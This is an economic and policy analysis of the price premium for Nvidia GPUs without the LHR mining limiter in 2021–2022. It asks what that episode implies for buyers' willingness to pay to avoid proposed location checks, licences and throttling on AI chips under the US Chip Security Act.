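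Nvidia did not announce that it had removed the limiter, but independent tests indicate that it did. In PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), Ridley used an RTX 3080 Ti to mine Ethereum Classic, whose calculations also triggered the limiter. The new driver raised the card's speed from 75 to 103 MH/s. BlockTempo, a Chinese-language cryptocurrency news site, described video tests in which a revised RTX 3060 reached 47 MH/s and an RTX 3050 rose from 24–25 to 29 MH/s.

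Nvidia probably dropped code that no longer had a purpose. TechPowerUp called the change a last-ditch effort to clear unsold RTX 30 cards, which is hard to believe because few miners were left to buy them. Ridley calculated that a card drawing 300 watts would need about 600 MH/s to come close to breaking even at the energy prices of the time, almost six times what the unlocked 3080 Ti achieved.

The RTX 40 series probably never had a limiter. PC Gamer knew of no mention of one on the RTX 4090, the first card in the series, which went on sale on 12 October. By then Nvidia had no Ethereum miners to deter. Before the Merge, some forum users had argued that full-rate RTX 30 cards would keep their value because miners would move to other coins and because later GeForce cards would also be limited. Both expectations appear to have been wrong.

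### What the two versions are worth today

With a current driver, an LHR card does everything its full-rate counterpart does. WhatToMine's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Ti LHR* notes the driver change and lists the card at 60 MH/s, the full rate. A buyer therefore has no reason to pay more for either version if age, condition and warranty are the same.

Some listings still label cards as LHR or non-LHR. Zotac, a board partner, has offered a refurbished 3060 Ti LHR for $230.99 with an estimated Ethereum hash rate of 25 MH/s, which has been wrong since October 2022. In *anyone buy a high end gpu from a mining rig?*, a forum discussion from September 2023 or later, a user had found former Ethereum miners advertising their cards as "non LHR", including an RTX 3080 for $285. The user had just learned what the term meant and mainly wanted to know whether mining had worn out the components.

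## What the premium shows about willingness to pay to avoid a restriction

Lost mining speed accounts for most of the premium in August 2021, the month with the best price evidence. An LHR RTX 3060 Ti mining 30% more slowly than a full-rate card cost 32% less. Other reasons to prefer full-rate cards therefore explain little of the premium. These cards did not depend on unlocking software, they were becoming scarce, and some people objected to the limiter on principle.

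### Four explanations for the premium

| Explanation | Expected size | Expected timing | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost mining income | At most what the missing speed would earn | Follows mining income, shrinks with each unlock, ends with the Merge | Miners |
| Certainty | More than the income lost at the unlocked speed | Largest while unlocks are new, ends with the Merge | Miners |
| Dislike of restrictions | Unrelated to mining speed | Lasts until Nvidia removes the limiter in October 2022 | Miners and gamers |
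| Scarcity | As much as the keenest buyers will pay | Grows as full-rate cards sell out | Anyone with a use for the extra speed |

The August prices fit the lost-income explanation well. Buyers of a full-rate 3060 Ti paid $400 for an extra 18 MH/s, or about $22 per MH/s, while an LHR card cost about $20 per MH/s. If miners set both prices, certainty and dislike of the restriction together added at most about $35 per card. On the RTX 3080, the extra speed cost only $10–14 per MH/s at the lowest full-rate prices, so there is no sign that buyers paid anything beyond the value of the speed. However, if gamers set the price of LHR cards, that price does not show how miners valued speed, and the other motives could have mattered more.

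Miners had good reason to value certainty about mining speed. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070* reports that the BIOS of these LHR cards required driver version 466.71 or later, so owners could not go back to a driver without the limiter. To get more than half speed on Ethereum, they had to rely on other companies' software. Nvidia could tighten the limiter on newly made models, as it did in January 2022, but it could not force miners to update, so an owner with a working combination of driver and mining software could keep using it.

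A small risk would have been enough to explain the $35. If full speed was worth $1,250 to a miner, an LHR card was worth $875 at 70% speed with the unlock and $625 at 50% speed without it. A 10% chance that the unlock would immediately stop working would reduce the card's value from $875 to $850, its actual price. But unlocks could also improve, and a 7% chance of getting full speed immediately would cancel out that risk, so uncertainty did not necessarily raise the premium.

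The value of certainty also cannot explain the $300 premium that a forum user reported in late March 2022. At February's mining income, the extra speed of an unrestricted 3060 Ti would have earned at most about $104 by the Merge. Even if the unlock had failed on the day of purchase and the LHR card had dropped to half speed, the loss would have been at most $174. A miner would have paid $300 only if they expected mining to last much longer or pay much better. The $100 premium reported earlier can be explained without that expectation.

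The full unlock in May 2022 could have shown how much buyers would pay for certainty alone, because LHR cards then mined as fast as unrestricted ones but still needed special software. But mining income collapsed at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Cibean, in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*, already expected the unlock to matter less because Ethereum would soon stop using miners.

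Some people disliked the limiter. In *Will LHR cards have a lower MSRP?*, forum user kevinc313 (2021) hesitated to pay more than $500 for an RTX 3080 Ti or any other limited card, expected a lower resale value, and wondered whether Nvidia would next ban "content creation" on gaming cards. Readers commenting on Liu's *Nvidia CMP 30HX Mining GPU Hits The Market For $723* called the limiter sabotage and a misuse of engineering. These comments show attitudes rather than purchases. The 3080 Ti sold for an average of $1,815 in August 2021, so a buyer with a $500 limit had no influence on its price.

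Others were happy to get a limited card. KevinDontDance was waiting for an RTX 3080 through EVGA's trade-up programme when the company switched the order to an LHR model, which it said would speed up delivery. The buyer reacted with "that rules" (*Unofficial 3080 Step Up Queue Thread*, 2021).

The four weeks between the Merge on 15 September 2022 and reports of the driver without a limiter on 13 October are the best test of whether buyers disliked the restriction itself. It was still in place, so buyers who objected to it on principle should have paid more for full-rate cards, even though it no longer cost anyone Ethereum income. The comparison of eBay and shop prices shows no such premium in September, though it could have missed a small one.

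Scarcity helps explain why sellers could charge a premium. Both versions cost about the same to make, so if Nvidia had supplied as many full-rate cards as miners wanted, competition between sellers would have pushed the premium towards zero. Instead, more than 80% of the RTX 30 chips it shipped in the quarter to 1 August 2021 were LHR, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* (2021). This is consistent with the retailers still receiving mostly full-rate cards in late July, because chips take time to reach shops and the total includes models that came only with the limiter.

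The timing of the premium's decline suggests that it depended on both a limited supply of full-rate cards and buyers who could earn money from the extra speed. Full-rate cards had largely gone out of production by early 2022, yet their premium had probably shrunk by then, and it was close to zero after the Merge. Miners selling used cards replenished the supply from about April, which weakens this evidence.

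### The marginal buyer and the average buyer

The premium reflects what the marginal buyer would pay to avoid the limiter. Buyers who valued the extra speed more highly would have paid more than they did, so the premium does not measure what buyers would have paid on average.

The table shows how much miners' valuations could differ with their expectations about the Merge. It values the extra 18 MH/s of a full-rate 3060 Ti at the November income rate of $0.082 per MH/s per day, counting from 20 August 2021 and before electricity costs.

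| Expected end of mining | Days of mining | Value of the extra speed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2022 | 223 | $330 |
| 30 June 2022 | 314 | $460 |
| 15 September 2022 (actual date) | 391 | $580 |

Miners facing the same $400 premium would have valued the full-rate card differently depending on when they expected mining to end. A miner who expected it to end in March would have bought the LHR card. One who expected it to end in June would have bought the full-rate card and thought it was worth $60 more than its price. For a miner who guessed the actual date, that difference would have been $180.

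Cheap electricity made much less difference. Smith and Cutress listed the 3060 Ti at 120 watts for 60 MH/s, so the extra speed needed about 36 watts if power use rose in proportion. Over 314 days, that would have cost $27 at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour and $8 at $0.03. A miner paying the lower rate should have been willing to pay only about $20 more for the unrestricted card than one paying the higher rate.

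Miners bought a quarter of all GPUs sold in the first half of 2021, according to Digital Trends. Yet Wilson cites a June 2021 report in which an Nvidia spokesperson described Ethereum mining as the main source of demand. A minority of buyers can strongly influence prices if they are the highest bidders. Suppose a quarter of buyers would pay $400 to avoid the limiter and the rest would pay nothing. The average willingness to pay would be $100, but the premium could be $400 as long as there were fewer full-rate cards than miners wanted. If there were more, sellers would have to sell some to gamers, and the premium would disappear even though miners valued the speed as much as before.

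### Did gamers pay extra?

A full-rate card gave gamers no advantage while playing. TechSpot tested an LHR version of the Asus TUF RTX 3080 in August 2021 and found that it had the same cooler, temperatures and gaming performance as the full-rate card. TechSpot saw "no reason" for gamers to spend more.

Resale value was one possible reason to pay the premium. In the September 2021 forum discussion that included Channel_4, another user, kraade, wrote that the limiter had reduced the resale value of the Ti cards most. A gamer who paid $400 extra for an unrestricted 3060 Ti that August could have recovered the money by selling in the autumn, when the premium probably grew. Based on the two forum reports, selling in March 2022 would have recovered only $100–300 of it, and selling in June probably almost nothing.

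Gamers could also mine when they weren't playing. At 12 hours a day and the November income rate, the extra mining speed would have taken 540 days to earn back $400, but mining ended after 391 days. A gamer who mined part-time therefore had reason to pay some premium, but less than someone who mined around the clock.

None of the dated prices include enough detail to tell whether a gamer paid them. SunnyD, the only buyer on record as wanting a card specifically because it was full-rate, planned to pass it on to a brother who mined. Some gamers probably paid extra, but there is no evidence that they affected the premium.

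### The limiter as a damaged good

Economists call a product a damaged good when its maker has deliberately made it worse. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) argues that manufacturers do this to charge different customers different prices. It also shows that the result can be a Pareto improvement, in which someone gains and nobody loses.

The worse version of a product may be no cheaper to make. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) describes a Sharp DVD player that could play European discs, but the plastic cover on its remote control hid the necessary button. Owners discovered they could restore the feature by cutting a hole in the cover.

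McAfee worked out when a seller gains from offering two versions. Let v be the most a customer would pay for the full product, λ(v) the most the same customer would pay for the damaged one, and c the cost of making either. Selling both is profitable if this ratio falls as v rises, near the price the seller would charge for the full product alone:

(λ(v) − c) / (v − c)

Selling a damaged version alongside the original adds profit only if the damage removes a larger percentage of the product's value for the customers who would pay most than for other customers. If the percentage is the same for everyone, the second version never adds profit.

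A simplified example shows why a mining limiter could meet this condition. Suppose a card costs $300 to make. Ten miners would pay $1,200 for a full-rate card and $600 for one at half speed, while 30 gamers would pay $600 for either. The ratio is one third for miners and 1 for gamers. If the seller offers only a full-rate card, it earns the most by charging $600 and selling 40 cards, for a profit of $12,000. With two versions, it can charge miners $1,200 and gamers $600, for a profit of $18,000.

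Miners lose in that example because they would otherwise have paid $600. But with only 15 gamers, a seller with one version would charge $1,200 and sell only to miners. Adding a limited version at slightly under $600 would then be a Pareto improvement, because gamers could buy a card and miners would pay no more than before.

The limiter was close to McAfee's ideal form of damage, which keeps the product as useful as possible to customers who would pay less and makes it as unattractive as possible to those who would pay more. It halved the Ethereum mining rate and left gaming performance unchanged. McAfee also points out that if the damage saves no money, a competitive market would offer only the better version. This fits the behaviour of Nvidia's board partners, who competed with each other and reportedly kept making full-rate cards for as long as Nvidia let them.

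Nvidia's prices do not fit the theory, though. When the LHR cards came out, Wccftech (2021) reported that their list prices would stay the same. A seller using the limiter to charge two prices for the same model would have offered miners full-rate versions of the 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 at a higher list price, but Nvidia largely phased those versions out. The premium mostly went to the board partners, shops and resellers that still had some. Nvidia also did not need a second version to find more customers during the shortage.

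The theory fits better if the second product is Nvidia's line of Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs), because Nvidia could sell LHR cards to gamers and CMPs to miners at different prices. Smith and Cutress thought this suited a company that had built its business on strict market segmentation. But a CMP had no display outputs, which made it useless to gamers, even second-hand, so it was not simply a better version of an LHR card.

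### What the dedicated mining cards cost

CMP prices are useful because almost none of the price is for gaming. In March 2021, the Canadian mining company Hut 8 (2021) announced that it had bought $30 million worth of CMPs with a total speed of about 1,600 gigahashes per second. The other two prices in the table are asking prices from shops in Dubai for the CMP 30HX (Liu) and the CMP 170HX (Islam, *Nvidia's top-of-the-line CMP cryptomining GPU*).

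| Purchase or listing | Price | Hash rate (MH/s) | Price per MH/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut 8 bulk order, March 2021 | $30 million | About 1,600,000 | $19 |
| CMP 30HX, March 2021 | $724 | 26 | $28 |
| CMP 170HX, autumn 2021 | $4,300 | 164 | $26 |

In August 2021, an unrestricted 3060 Ti cost about $22 more than the LHR model for each extra MH/s, which is within this range. Miners were apparently willing to pay about as much per MH/s for a card useful only for mining, which supports the lost-income explanation. The comparison is rough because the prices come from different months and only Hut 8's is known to be a sale price.

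CMPs were rarely a bargain. Hut 8 paid slightly less per MH/s for them than eBay buyers paid for a full-rate 3060 Ti or 3080 in late March, but deliveries would not begin until May. The 30HX used the same type of chip as the GTX 1660 Super, an older gaming card. The 30HX cost about $689 before tax, while the GTX 1660 Super started at $699 and could also drive a monitor. TechRadar's *Gigabyte Nvidia CMP 30HX for sale online* listed several older gaming cards that mined at least as fast as the 30HX and cost less.

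HotHardware's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Is Ready To Mine Mountains Of Ethereum* estimated that the 170HX could make about $330 a month in profit. At that rate it would take 13 months to pay for itself, and gamers would not buy it afterwards. A Japanese seller asked about $5,290 for one and found no buyer.

The CMPs were also less efficient on paper. Smith and Cutress calculated 0.27 MH/s per watt for the 90HX, compared with 0.44 for the RTX 3080, and concluded that the 90HX would make sense only at around $600. At that price, it would cost $7 per MH/s, about the same as a 3080 at its MSRP. These figures may exaggerate the gap, because Nvidia gave the CMP figures for standard clock speeds, while the GeForce figures appear to come from cards tuned for mining.

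Nvidia sold $266 million of CMPs in the quarter to 1 August 2021. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Continues its Record Breaking Run With a Huge Q2 Result* says Nvidia had predicted $400 million. At Hut 8's price, $266 million would have bought about 14 million MH/s, less than 2% of Ethereum's hash rate just before the Merge. A year later, Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* described CMP revenue as "nominal". Wuebbling had said that CMPs did not meet GeForce specifications and so took no cards away from gamers. Even if that was true of every CMP, miners bought too few to relieve much of the shortage.

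### Did the limiter help gamers?

In May 2021, Wuebbling wrote that the limiter would get "more GeForce cards at better prices" to gamers. There is fairly good evidence that it lowered prices. In August, an LHR 3060 Ti sold on eBay for about $400 less than a full-rate one. TechSpot thought the limiter was helping to lower prices, though it also credited competition from AMD's RX 6600 XT.

The $400 difference is probably more than the limiter saved a gamer. If every 3060 Ti had kept its full speed, miners would have had more of them to choose from, and the price would probably have been lower than the $1,250 they paid when such cards were scarce. Even with the limiter, an LHR 3060 Ti cost more than twice Nvidia's suggested price. In May 2021, when mining income was near its peak, *Nvidia to throttle hash rates of new GeForce RTX GPUs* (Thacker, 2021) reported RTX 3060 cards on Amazon in the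 UK for £800–1,000, against a list price of £299, although that model had been limited since its launch.

Notebookcheck's *Crypto miners reveal Nvidia's LHR solution to get GeForce RTX 30 series* summarises PCMag interviews from early 2022 in which miners were dismissive of the limiter. One called it "pointless", and another had bought LHR cards because scalpers were "taking everything". NiceHash said the limiter had not discouraged miners at all. The shortage left them little choice, and a fast LHR card at 70–75% of its full speed could still earn more than a cheaper full-rate model. HotHardware's *NVIDIA’s GPU Hash Rate Limiter Deemed Pointless By Cryptocurrency Miners* gives a similar account, possibly based on the same interviews.

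The limiter reduced what miners could earn from a card, and therefore what they would bid for it, but not to zero. LHR cards could therefore sell for less and still attract miners. At $850 and the November income rate, an LHR 3060 Ti would have paid for itself in 246 days before electricity, compared with 253 days for a full-rate card at $1,250. Miners had no financial reason to avoid LHR cards at that price, and gamers still paid less than they would have for a full-rate card.

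Lower bids from miners should also have moved some cards to gamers. Some people who would not have paid $1,250 for a 3060 Ti could afford one at $850, and with a fixed supply, each additional card they bought left one fewer for miners. But this effect could have been small, and better unlocks would have reduced it further. Smith and Cutress predicted in February 2021 that miners would still get most of the cards as long as mining paid well. TechPowerUp later wrote that the limiter had failed to improve the situation and that only the cryptocurrency crash and the Merge had brought prices down to a more acceptable level.

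The limiter therefore made some cards cheaper for gamers for a few months, but it did not end the shortage or stop miners from buying. It is unknown how many more cards reached gamers as a result. According to ForkLog, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company did not know what share of its gaming cards went to miners.

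## How far the evidence applies to AI chips with built-in controls

Several US bills and research proposals would build restrictions into chips such as Nvidia's H100, which train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. GeForce prices in 2021 are a poor guide to what buyers would pay to avoid these restrictions. Most of the premium for unrestricted GeForce cards reflected the mining income lost on restricted ones, whereas the AI chip control closest to becoming law would cost a lawful owner almost nothing.

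### What the controls would do

The simplest control is a location check. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites research suggesting that rolling out the necessary update to the chips' firmware (built-in software) might cost less than $1 million.

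A licence enforced by the chip goes further, because the chip stops working without one. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a small file, signed by a regulator, that allows one particular chip a set number of clock cycles, the basic steps in which a processor works. The chip counts them down and stops at zero until its owner supplies another licence. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, or about eight days at 1.5 GHz. An expired licence could instead slow the chip, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

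Usage limits restrict only some kinds of work. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest slowing the connections between chips so that nobody can combine the thousands of chips needed to train the most capable models. They want such limits to leave consumer uses unaffected, much as Nvidia's limiter did not affect gaming. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose sealing a second processor in the same enclosure as the AI chip. This processor could cap the computation in a training run, and an agreed group of parties could update its rules.

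Some of the hardware already exists. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the research organisation RAND found that the H100 already counts its operations and memory accesses, so a licence could cap them. But Ansari also cites an assessment that rated on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because no working prototypes existed. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make the controls secure enough.

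### The Chip Security Act

The US bill closest to requiring built-in controls is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to stop AI chips from reaching China illegally. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill's main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year of enactment, covered chips that are "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred" abroad must have a mechanism for verifying whether someone has diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be a location check or just periodic inspections.

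The Senate bill is stricter. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, it would require location verification for exported chips within 180 days. The government would also spend up to a year studying further mechanisms, including ones that verify what a chip is computing, and could require them within two years after that.

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported in July 2026 that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the act and two other chip bills. Negotiations continued in mid-November, and Rehman expected a final text in December.

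Nvidia may view the checks more favourably in private than its trade association does in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

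### What AI governance writers say about the limiter

Writers on AI chip governance rarely cite the limiter. Petrie does, but only to compare engineering difficulty, arguing that a licence would probably be simpler to build than the 2021 mining restriction because the chip would not have to distinguish between types of work. The paper does not discuss how either restriction affects prices.

Petrie also warns that if a manufacturer signs and releases one faulty firmware version, owners could exploit it indefinitely on any chip that still accepts it. Nvidia made this kind of mistake with driver 470.05 in March 2021. Petrie proposes a counter that can only go up and blocks older versions. Smith suspected that the revised RTX 3060 had one-way fuses, which would serve a similar purpose.

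Other authors use different precedents. The CNAS summary mentions iPhones that reject unauthorised apps, Google's checks on its data centre chips and hardware that prevents cheating in games. Rohlf (2024), in an essay on the CNAS and RAND reports, compares their proposals to digital rights management (DRM), which restricts the copying of films and games.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) contains the proposal most like Nvidia's limiter, though its review of existing hardware controls does not mention the limiter. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting the L2 cache, a store of recently used data on the chip, to an eighth of its capacity slowed the processing of a user's prompt by up to 80% but barely affected the writing of the answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the writing of the answer instead. Nvidia's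 limiter had to recognise Ethereum mining before slowing it, whereas this method targets one kind of work by restricting the resource it relies on most.

Ordinary computer users have also linked LHR to limits on AI chips. In a TechPowerUp forum discussion of export rules, one user doubted that "something akin to LHR cards" would satisfy the rules unless Nvidia physically disabled part of the chip. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, worried about future limits on AI training at home, gave "no crypto mining DRM" as one reason for using AMD cards. The reader clearly disliked the restriction itself but did not mention paying more to avoid it.

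### Comparing the two cases

| Point of comparison | LHR cards, 2021–2022 | Controls on AI chips | Likely premium compared with 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the buyer's main use | Slowed mining, not gaming | None from a location check; usage limits could slow AI work | Smaller for location checks |
| Income lost | 50%, then about 30% | From almost nothing to everything, if a licence expires | Smaller for location checks, possibly larger for licences |
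| Unrestricted chips on sale | Yes, new and used | Few legal ones abroad if the act passes | Larger where they exist, but often only on the black market |
| Expected duration | Months, with mining due to end | Possibly the chip's whole working life | Larger |
| Legality of removal | Companies offered unlocks openly | Exporters would have to report tampering | Larger for legal unrestricted chips |

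A location check needs only an occasional reply from the chip, so it should take almost no computing time. It also could not read or monitor the chip's work, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act. A company that keeps its chips where it said it would should therefore notice little effect, like a gamer with an LHR card. The check would affect smugglers, as the LHR limit affected miners, but smugglers have more to lose because they could lose the whole chip if detected.

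Unrestricted AI chips could be much harder to buy legally than unrestricted GPUs were in 2021 and 2022. Full-rate GeForce cards stayed legal to buy and resell, and AMD's cards had no limiter. Under the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), the rules would apply to chips by export category, so buyers could not avoid them by switching to another American manufacturer. The draft also covers transfers within a foreign country, so an older chip there might need the required mechanism before its owner could legally resell it. That would leave little room for a premium on the open second-hand market.

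Rohlf argues that controls offer no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has them, because buyers will take the easiest route to the computing power they need. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes renting chips remotely through cloud services as "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. As long as renting remains possible, it limits what these buyers should pay for an unrestricted chip.

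Even discarded mining hardware could be a substitute. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) reports tests of whether Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a mining card no longer useful for mining Ethereum, could ease China's shortage of AI computing power.

Buyers in 2021 could reasonably expect the limiter to matter for only a short time, because Ethereum planned to stop using miners. Demand for AI computing has no similar planned end.

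AI chip controls could also be harder to remove. Miners did not have to install updates, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest blocking a chip unless it regularly installs new firmware, for example every three months. But governments would be better equipped to break a control than miners were. Rohlf expects them to find any flaw, and O'Gara and colleagues call for more research into how users might get around throttling. If buyers expected an easy bypass, they would pay less for an unrestricted chip, as they should have for GeForce cards after each unlock.

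The law could also discourage people from removing the controls. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, notes that the Chip Security Act would require exporters to report credible evidence of tampering. In May 2026, the Senate passed a separate bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). If tampering becomes riskier, a legal chip without a control is worth more, but legal risk lowers what a careful buyer will pay for a smuggled one.

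### Chinese prices as a second test

Chinese prices cannot yet be used to measure the premium a second time, because no dated pair of prices from 2025 or 2026 is available for restricted and unrestricted versions of the same AI chip.

The closest equivalents to LHR cards were the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China after the United States banned exports of the A100 and H100. They used the same hardware with slower connections between chips, which left them with about 70% of the original performance, according to Pocketmags' *Nvidia swerves Chinese sanctions*. If buyers paid only for performance, the banned version would cost 43% more than the export version, the same premium as for a full-rate GeForce card over an LHR card running at 70% of full speed.

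The actual price gap would also depend on how the banned chip reached China. Smuggling raises the price because the seller has to cover transport, middlemen and the risk of losing the goods. The buyer may get no warranty or support, which lowers the price. A premium of 60% over an H800 would therefore not show that buyers valued freedom from the restriction at 17% of the price.

A comparison from after the United States extended its ban to the A800 and H800 would be easier to interpret, because new imports of either version would have had to be smuggled. Stock that had arrived legally before the ban would still complicate it.

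Comparing the prices of the H100 and the H20, a later chip for China, allows another check. The H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running finished models), according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*. A buyer who needed chips only for inference would have no performance reason to pay more for an H100. But companies that train models might still set the H100's price, so a higher H100 price alone would not show that buyers dislike the H20.

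Buyers may also distrust a chip because they wrongly believe it has a built-in control. China's internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor for tracking H20 chips and disabling them remotely, CPO Magazine reported. Nvidia denied that its chips have such features. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that such features would give attackers weaknesses to exploit and undermine users' confidence. A Chinese company that paid more to avoid the H20 for this reason would be protecting itself against the financial risk of a shutdown or trouble with its own regulator, even if the suspicion is wrong.

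To isolate buyers' dislike of a built-in control, a researcher would need to compare two chips with the same speed, legal status and risk of later restrictions, only one of which had the control.

### A hypothetical AI chip

The ceiling formula for GeForce cards also works for an AI chip if rental income replaces mining income. The example compares a control that reduces the owner's income by 5% with one that costs nothing today but might become stricter. All the inputs are assumptions chosen for simple arithmetic, not market data.

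| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Price of the controlled chip | $30,000 |
| Rental income | $2 an hour, with the chip rented out 80% of the time |
| Remaining working life | Four years |
| Electricity and other costs | Equal for both versions |
| Unrestricted version | Legal to use and never restricted later |

The chip earns $38.40 a day, or about $56,000 over four years if rents stay level. If rents fall by 30% each year, it earns about $35,500. The table shows the most an owner should pay for the unrestricted version, with that amount as a percentage of the chip's price in brackets.

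| Control | Level rents | Rents fall 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 5% of income from the first day | $2,800 (9%) | $1,780 (6%) |
| 10% chance of taking 20% of income after two years | $560 (2%) | $230 (1%) |
| 10% chance of shutting the chip down after two years | $2,800 (9%) | $1,170 (4%) |

If rents stay level, losing 5% of the income justifies a premium of 9%, because the owner also uses that income to pay for electricity, buildings and other equipment. Those costs stay the same, so the whole loss reduces what the owner can pay for the chip.

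Avoiding a possible later restriction justifies a much smaller premium unless the restriction is severe or very likely. If rents stay level, a 20% loss after two years would need a 50% chance of happening to justify the same premium as the certain 5% loss. If rents fall, it would need a 76% chance, because the chip earns most of its income before the restriction takes effect.

Such a change is a realistic concern. The Senate bill provides for additional mechanisms later, and CNAS lists the ability to install controls before governments need them as an advantage. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues recognise that owners may fear "arbitrarily restrictive rule sets". They suggest letting every chip return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a maximum number of connected chips. Owners who never exceed that maximum would then lose most of their reason to pay a premium.

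If a location check gave a smuggler a 50% chance of losing the chip after two years, the smuggler would pay up to $14,000 to avoid it, assuming rents stayed level. That would be five times the value of avoiding the 5% control, and nearly all of it would be the expected cost of getting caught.
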